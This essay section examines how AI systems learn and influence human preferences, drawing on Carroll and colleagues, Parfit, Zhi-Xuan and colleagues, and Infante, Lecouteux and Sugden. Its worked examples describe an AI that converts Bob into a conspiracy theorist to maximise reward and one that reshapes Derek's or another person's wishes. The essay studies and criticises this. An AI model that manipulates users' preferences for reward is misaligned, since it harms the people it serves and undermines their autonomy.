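The recommendations in this table depend on details that seem unimportant, so it would be a mistake to just count how many objectives favour each choice. ParetoUD favours refusing only because the land goes to the peasants if the wife does nothing. If the law had required her signature to give the land away, ParetoUD would have left it with her husband. And if the designer starts the model on the day the husband asks for the land back, the young man is no longer one of the selves he could become, and every objective except the privileged one favours consenting.

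In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob at first scores being shown them at −100, but the first showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at 100. An AI that maximises real-time reward over three steps will convert him, for a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Most people would find this objectionable. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story can reverse this reaction without changing the mathematics. The same numbers could describe a child who hates the first piano lesson and loves all the later ones. So the right answer may depend on facts that the model doesn't contain.

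Another example is adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves only his initial wishes will push him to become a poet, after which he hates being one and scores every further step at −10. The example is useful because it shows that an AI can have a reason to change Derek even if it ignores all his later wishes, which one might not expect.

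Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use. They count beliefs and emotions, as well as preferences, as cognitive states, so a designer could represent all three Russian husbands as a man with an early reward function and a late one. This avoids choosing a diagnosis too soon, but the model then can't distinguish a man who has learned something about farming from one who has grown fond of being rich.

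*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. Kanwal and Tran propose that designers control how an AI influences their development, so that changes remain coherent, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. The Russian's socialism would belong to the layers of identity and values, which explains why losing it seems more serious than a change in his taste for wine. But reflection may not settle the dispute about the land, because the young man endorses his socialism on reflection and the older man may endorse having outgrown it.

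### What a single number leaves out

The Russian wants to give the land away, and he also has a view about what it would mean to stop wanting to. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly evaluate a change from one reward function to another. A designer could penalise the loss of his ideals by, say, 50, but the simulated man would then give them up for anything worth 51, as he would any other comfort. The man in the original case seems to use his ideals to judge his other wants, much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict judges his craving.

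A number also doesn't record why someone wants something, so a learner can mistake a means for an end, as with the person who eats vegetables only for their health. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes splitting the value of an outcome o into two parts:

V(o) = r(o) + sum over other outcomes of (how much o changes their expected value)

Here r(o) is what the outcome is worth in itself. Suppose one young Russian cares only about whether the peasants have enough to eat, which is worth 10 to him. He thinks the chance is 90% if they get the land and 30% if they don't, so the gift of land is worth 9 − 3 = 6 to him. Another thinks private estates are unjust and values the gift itself at 6. If both learn that the land would make no difference to the food supply, the gift loses its value for the first man but is still worth 6 to the second.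 A planning model can represent this difference, but only if the designer includes hunger among the states. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should serve a want that rests on a false belief, as when someone wants to smoke because they think it is harmless.

The wife's motives raise a similar problem. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an ordinary reward function can't easily express the wish to keep a promise, because it depends only on the present state. On the day her husband asks for the land back, the document, the estate and the husband are all the same whether or not she gave her word twenty years ago. The designer has to add "has promised" to the state, and will probably think to do so only after deciding that promises matter.

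Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a reward function puts everything on one scale. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may have no preference between the two without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a small payment for moving should decide the choice, but it probably wouldn't. Suppose such a person, offered the choice many times, picks each option half the time. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 infers that the options are worth the same and predicts that a bonus worth 0.5 for moving will raise the share of moves to 62%. If the share stays at half, the learner can only infer that the person doesn't care about money.

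Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention representing such gaps with rewards that have several separate components, or with utilities given as ranges instead of single numbers. A designer could value staying at between 3 and 8 and moving at between 4 and 7, then mark a learner wrong for ranking them. But this makes a test harder to score, because a learner with too little data to rank any two options would also leave these two unranked.

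Some choices seem to create the values that would justify them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count acts of will, such as the intention to pursue a particular career, among people's reasons for acting. A student who can't decide between law and medicine might pick law and from then on care about being a good lawyer. If the designer gives law a higher value before the choice, the student discovers a preference instead of forming one. If the designer makes whichever career the student picks worth 10 and the other worth 5, the student will be glad either way, and a learner asked beforehand which one the student wants has no preference to find. Research that Kanwal and Tran review suggests that real people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preferences were weak.

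Even the list of states can contain values. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. She no longer believes in separating meat from dairy, yet when she plans lunch she still asks "meat or dairy?" That question leads her to different meals than "spicy or not?" would. Aronowitz argues that Masha continues to value parts of her old life, because they still shape how she divides up her options.

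This may be only a habit, and one that Masha herself would disown, but a designer still has to decide where to put it in the model. A learner will treat the habit as an error and help her overcome it if it is in the planner, but will protect it if it is in the reward function. Usually the designer will put it in neither, because building an environment starts with listing the states, and the list will reflect the designer's own way of dividing lunch into states.

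### Is it a bias or a taste?

Mindermann and Armstrong's planner can represent any bias, but Armstrong has since pointed out that people use the word "bias" for very different things. Running out of time to think affects how an agent predicts consequences. Weakness of will gives some wants too much weight. A prejudice has the same form as a preference. For example, a landowner who hates eating with peasants acts as if he had a negative reward for it, and we might call this a bias only because he wants to be rid of the feeling. When a recommender system leads someone to more and more extreme videos, the person's preferences change, and the bias belongs partly to the feedback loop between the person and the system.

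A designer who has only a planner and a fixed reward function may well put the prejudice in the reward function because it fits there. A learner that scores perfectly on the resulting test will seat the landowner away from the peasants for the rest of his life. Some economists define people's real preferences as what they would choose without their biases, but this definition is circular if a bias is simply a departure from real preferences.

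*Three anchorings* shows how little the behaviour itself reveals. It compares three experiments on what people will pay for chocolates:

- One is the experiment with social security digits that Mindermann and Armstrong cite. Almost everyone calls its effect a bias.
- In another, one seller is polite and the other is very rude, and people presumably offer the rude one less. Some would call this a bias, since rudeness doesn't change the chocolate, while others think that manners are a fair thing to pay for.
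- In the last, one batch is delicious and the other disgusting. Nobody would call the difference in price a bias.

Suppose that in each of the three experiments, one detail changes and the price falls from $8 to $5, so the three records have the same structure. An assistant that treats the seller's rudeness as irrelevant will send its user to the rude shop to save a dollar, while one that treats it as a matter of taste will pay up to $3 more to avoid it. *Three anchorings* proposes using people's models of themselves and each other, because people very often agree about what is irrational. This seems promising for the digits but helps least with cases like the rude seller, which make up most of the cases that philosophers write about.

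The diagnosis can affect much more than the price of chocolate. Armstrong describes a person who prefers not to live past a hundred but who also, every year, wants to survive the coming year, and so will never want to die soon. They want this conflict to be resolved eventually, but left alone, they will never resolve it. An AI could prompt them to reflect in a way that removes the hundred-year limit, or in a way that later removes their wish to survive another year, in which case they would die within the century.

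If the designer treats the yearly wish to go on living as weakness of will, the person really wants the limit of a hundred years. If the designer treats the limit as a mistaken forecast of how bad old age will be, the person really wants to go on living. The person's wish for consistency doesn't determine which reading is correct, because reflection that led to either one would satisfy it. Whichever kind of reflection the AI prompts, the person will no longer feel the conflict, so their contentment afterwards isn't evidence that the AI chose correctly.

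### Perhaps there is nobody underneath

All these translations assume that a person's errors hide a consistent set of wants. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, think this assumption is unfounded. They criticise a common method in behavioural economics, which treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to work out what the person would have chosen without them. They argue that this method models a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. A designer who plants a reward function and wraps a biased planner around it builds an agent with the same structure.

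In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether the first price is too high or the second too low, and there may be no correct price.

Infante and colleagues' main argument concerns Joe, who takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They imagine a SuperReasoner with Joe's feelings but with unlimited intelligence, information, attention and self-control. SuperReasoner knows precisely how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. Infante and colleagues see no reason why these facts must determine which is better overall. If they don't, SuperReasoner can take whatever is at the front, as Joe does, without making an error in reasoning. So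 removing every error from Joe's thinking might not reveal a stable preference. If rationality required a ranking of the two, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and we would learn nothing about Joe from it.

A designer can easily give Joe a hidden preference anyway. Suppose that the planner adds 2 to the value of whatever is at the front:

| Planted values | Cake at the front | Fruit at the front |
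|---|---|---|
| Cake 2, fruit 3 | Takes cake (4 against 3) | Takes fruit (5 against 2) |
| Cake 3, fruit 2 | Takes cake (5 against 2) | Takes fruit (4 against 3) |

A learner that sees only which item Joe takes can't distinguish these two agents. If it answers that Joe has no preference, it is wrong about both. On Infante and colleagues' view, though, that may be the best answer about the man the agents were modelled on.

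Infante and colleagues make a similar objection to models in which people distort probabilities, as Chan and colleagues' optimistic agents do. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Standard theory doesn't allow this combination, because both choices come down to whether to give up an 11% chance of $500,000 for a 10% chance of $2.5 million. A model can fit the choices by supposing that people treat the step from 99% to certainty as larger than the step from 10% to 11%. One proposed method then "corrects" this distortion to find what people really want. Infante and colleagues question where the error is. People choose as if they had false beliefs about the probabilities, but this doesn't show that they have any, since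 the experimenter told them the probabilities and they could repeat them if asked.

The objection is weaker for some hard cases than for others. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays a higher price for the same electricity has made a mistake. They also think a model with a calculating system and an automatic one may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. They doubt it suits everyday inconsistency, because the slow, reflective part of the mind evolved later and may mainly assist the automatic part rather than be able to make all our decisions itself.

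Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise the philosopher Daniel Hausman's account, and he disputed their argument. In their reply, *On the Econ within* (2016), they acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the method differently, arguing that economists can appeal to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, without supposing that a flawless reasoner is hidden inside anyone. But "always cake" and "always fruit" are equally consistent rankings, so a designer can't use consistency alone to choose which one to plant for Joe.

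### Why build the model anyway?

Two readers of Parfit's story can disagree about what the wife should do without noticing that one imagines a weak-willed husband and the other a husband whose convictions have changed. They would discover this if they both wrote the simulation, because the designer has to specify whether the older man has learned anything, which Parfit's paragraph leaves partly to the reader. The designer also has to specify when the model starts and what happens if the wife does nothing, and the table of eight objectives shows that these two choices can reverse the advice.

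A simulation can also work as a thought experiment. Carroll and colleagues defend their tiny examples by arguing that one case is enough to show that an objective can fail. Readers can see that serving someone's initial wishes can mean changing those wishes without believing that real poets score each year at −10. One advantage of a simulation over a story is that its author has to accept whatever the calculation produces. Someone telling Bob's story might not have noticed that an AI has something to gain by converting him if it plans three steps ahead, but not if it plans two.

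A calculation can't show whether its author described the case correctly. The simulation of the time-inconsistent husband is a good one, but it answers a question that Parfit had set aside.

Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest use for models of this kind, which they call regularisation. For example, a study of unemployment may need to assign every job seeker one home, although some have two and some have none. The researcher picks an address without claiming to have discovered where the person really lives. A designer could likewise treat planted values as a simplification that makes a test possible. A learner that recovers those values has then recovered the simplification. The designer of the Russian's case should probably publish all three versions of it, with the answer that counts as correct in each.
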